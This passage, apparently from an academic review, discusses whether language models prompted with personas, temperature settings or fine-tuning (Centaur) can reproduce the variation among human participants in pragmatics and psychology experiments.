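Personas have one clear advantage over temperature because they can give a run a stable character. Researchers can measure this stability by asking the same persona the same question several times. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) does this with 1,000 personas, asking each one 15 questions three times in separate calls to GPT-5-mini. Any difference between the three answers to a question must come from sampling, because the persona's description stays the same.

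In *Stable Personas* (2026), only about 7 per cent of the variation in personas' scores came from differences between conversations under the same conditions. Moderate personas were less stable than extreme ones, and their portrayal varied between models. In one comparison, the average self-reported score was 15.7 for Claude and 22.1 for GPT OSS. A sample of simulated people could therefore depend on which model a researcher used.

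*Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that more detailed profiles improved predictions of individual people's answers to an international survey, especially in larger models. This held whether the model was instructed to play the respondent or simply to predict the answer. Survey answers may be easier to predict this way than choices in a reference game, because a profile that includes someone's attitudes already gives a lot of information about their other opinions.

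A model can follow a persona and still miss the purpose of a question. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared real and simulated participants in tests of product designs. At the end, the researchers asked whether participants had anything else to share. Many people took this as an invitation to comment on the test, but GPT always answered just yes or no, with none of the variation seen among people. It also sometimes said a product had helped it in real life, although participants had only seen a picture. The study is one of the few recent ones with results on pragmatic inference in simulated participants.

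A more ambitious approach is to fine-tune a model on human choices. In 2025, Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted people's next choices well from their earlier ones when tested on people whose data were not in its training. In one learning task, its simulated participants differed in a human-like way, with some planning ahead and others repeating choices that had been rewarded.

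Centaur is the best evidence that a model can produce different types of participant rather than just random variation, but the learning task did not involve implied meaning. Critics such as Schröder and colleagues also doubt that Centaur simulates human psychology, because its answers diverged from people's when Schröder's team reworded the questions. That would be a serious weakness in pragmatics, where meaning depends heavily on the speaker's exact words.

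### Can models replace participants?

Franke and colleagues advise against replacing people with models in psychological research. They note that a language model predicts differences between items but not between people, and in their own experiment even the predicted differences between items were wrong. They consider using temperature to represent differences between people, but expect that it would not fully reproduce the consistent listener types found in earlier experiments. They leave open whether models can reproduce this variation, but are sceptical given the evidence.

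Their experiment can't answer that question because each person played too few trials to show what type of listener they were, and the models had no personas. The sceptical conclusion therefore depends on other studies' findings about people and on how models normally produce answers.

The best reply to the claim that model runs differ only by chance is that researchers can create variation through the prompts. One prompt describes at most one kind of participant, so researchers should compare a human sample with many different prompts. Names and personas can supply the stable differences that temperature doesn't, and later answers can build on earlier ones if those stay in the model's context. The evidence from names, ages and repeated personas makes this reply reasonable, but it doesn't show that the differences match those found in people. In the pronoun study, the closest to a direct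 test in pragmatics, personas produced less than a third of the human variance.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the simulation. Saynova and colleagues want to use models to decide which studies are worth repeating with people. For that, a model only has to get the effects right, and they don't assume that it reproduces the distribution of human answers. At a temperature of 1, Mistral 7B's answers showed six effects in the 11 studies it could answer. Five of those effects had also held up when researchers repeated the studies with people, as had two others that Mistral's answers didn't show.

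*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) recommends using the default temperature, a fixed random seed, and no personas unless the research design calls for them. These choices make results easier to repeat and to compare with ordinary experiments, in which economists don't usually select participants by background. But a fixed seed tends to produce the same answer each time the prompt is the same, which makes it unsuitable for studying how people differ.

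For that aim, a researcher also has to avoid writing the human results into the personas. For example, a researcher could instruct the model to act as each of the three types of listener, with runs divided in the proportions that Mayn and Demberg found. If the model followed these instructions, its responses would match the human mixture, but only because the researcher had copied it.
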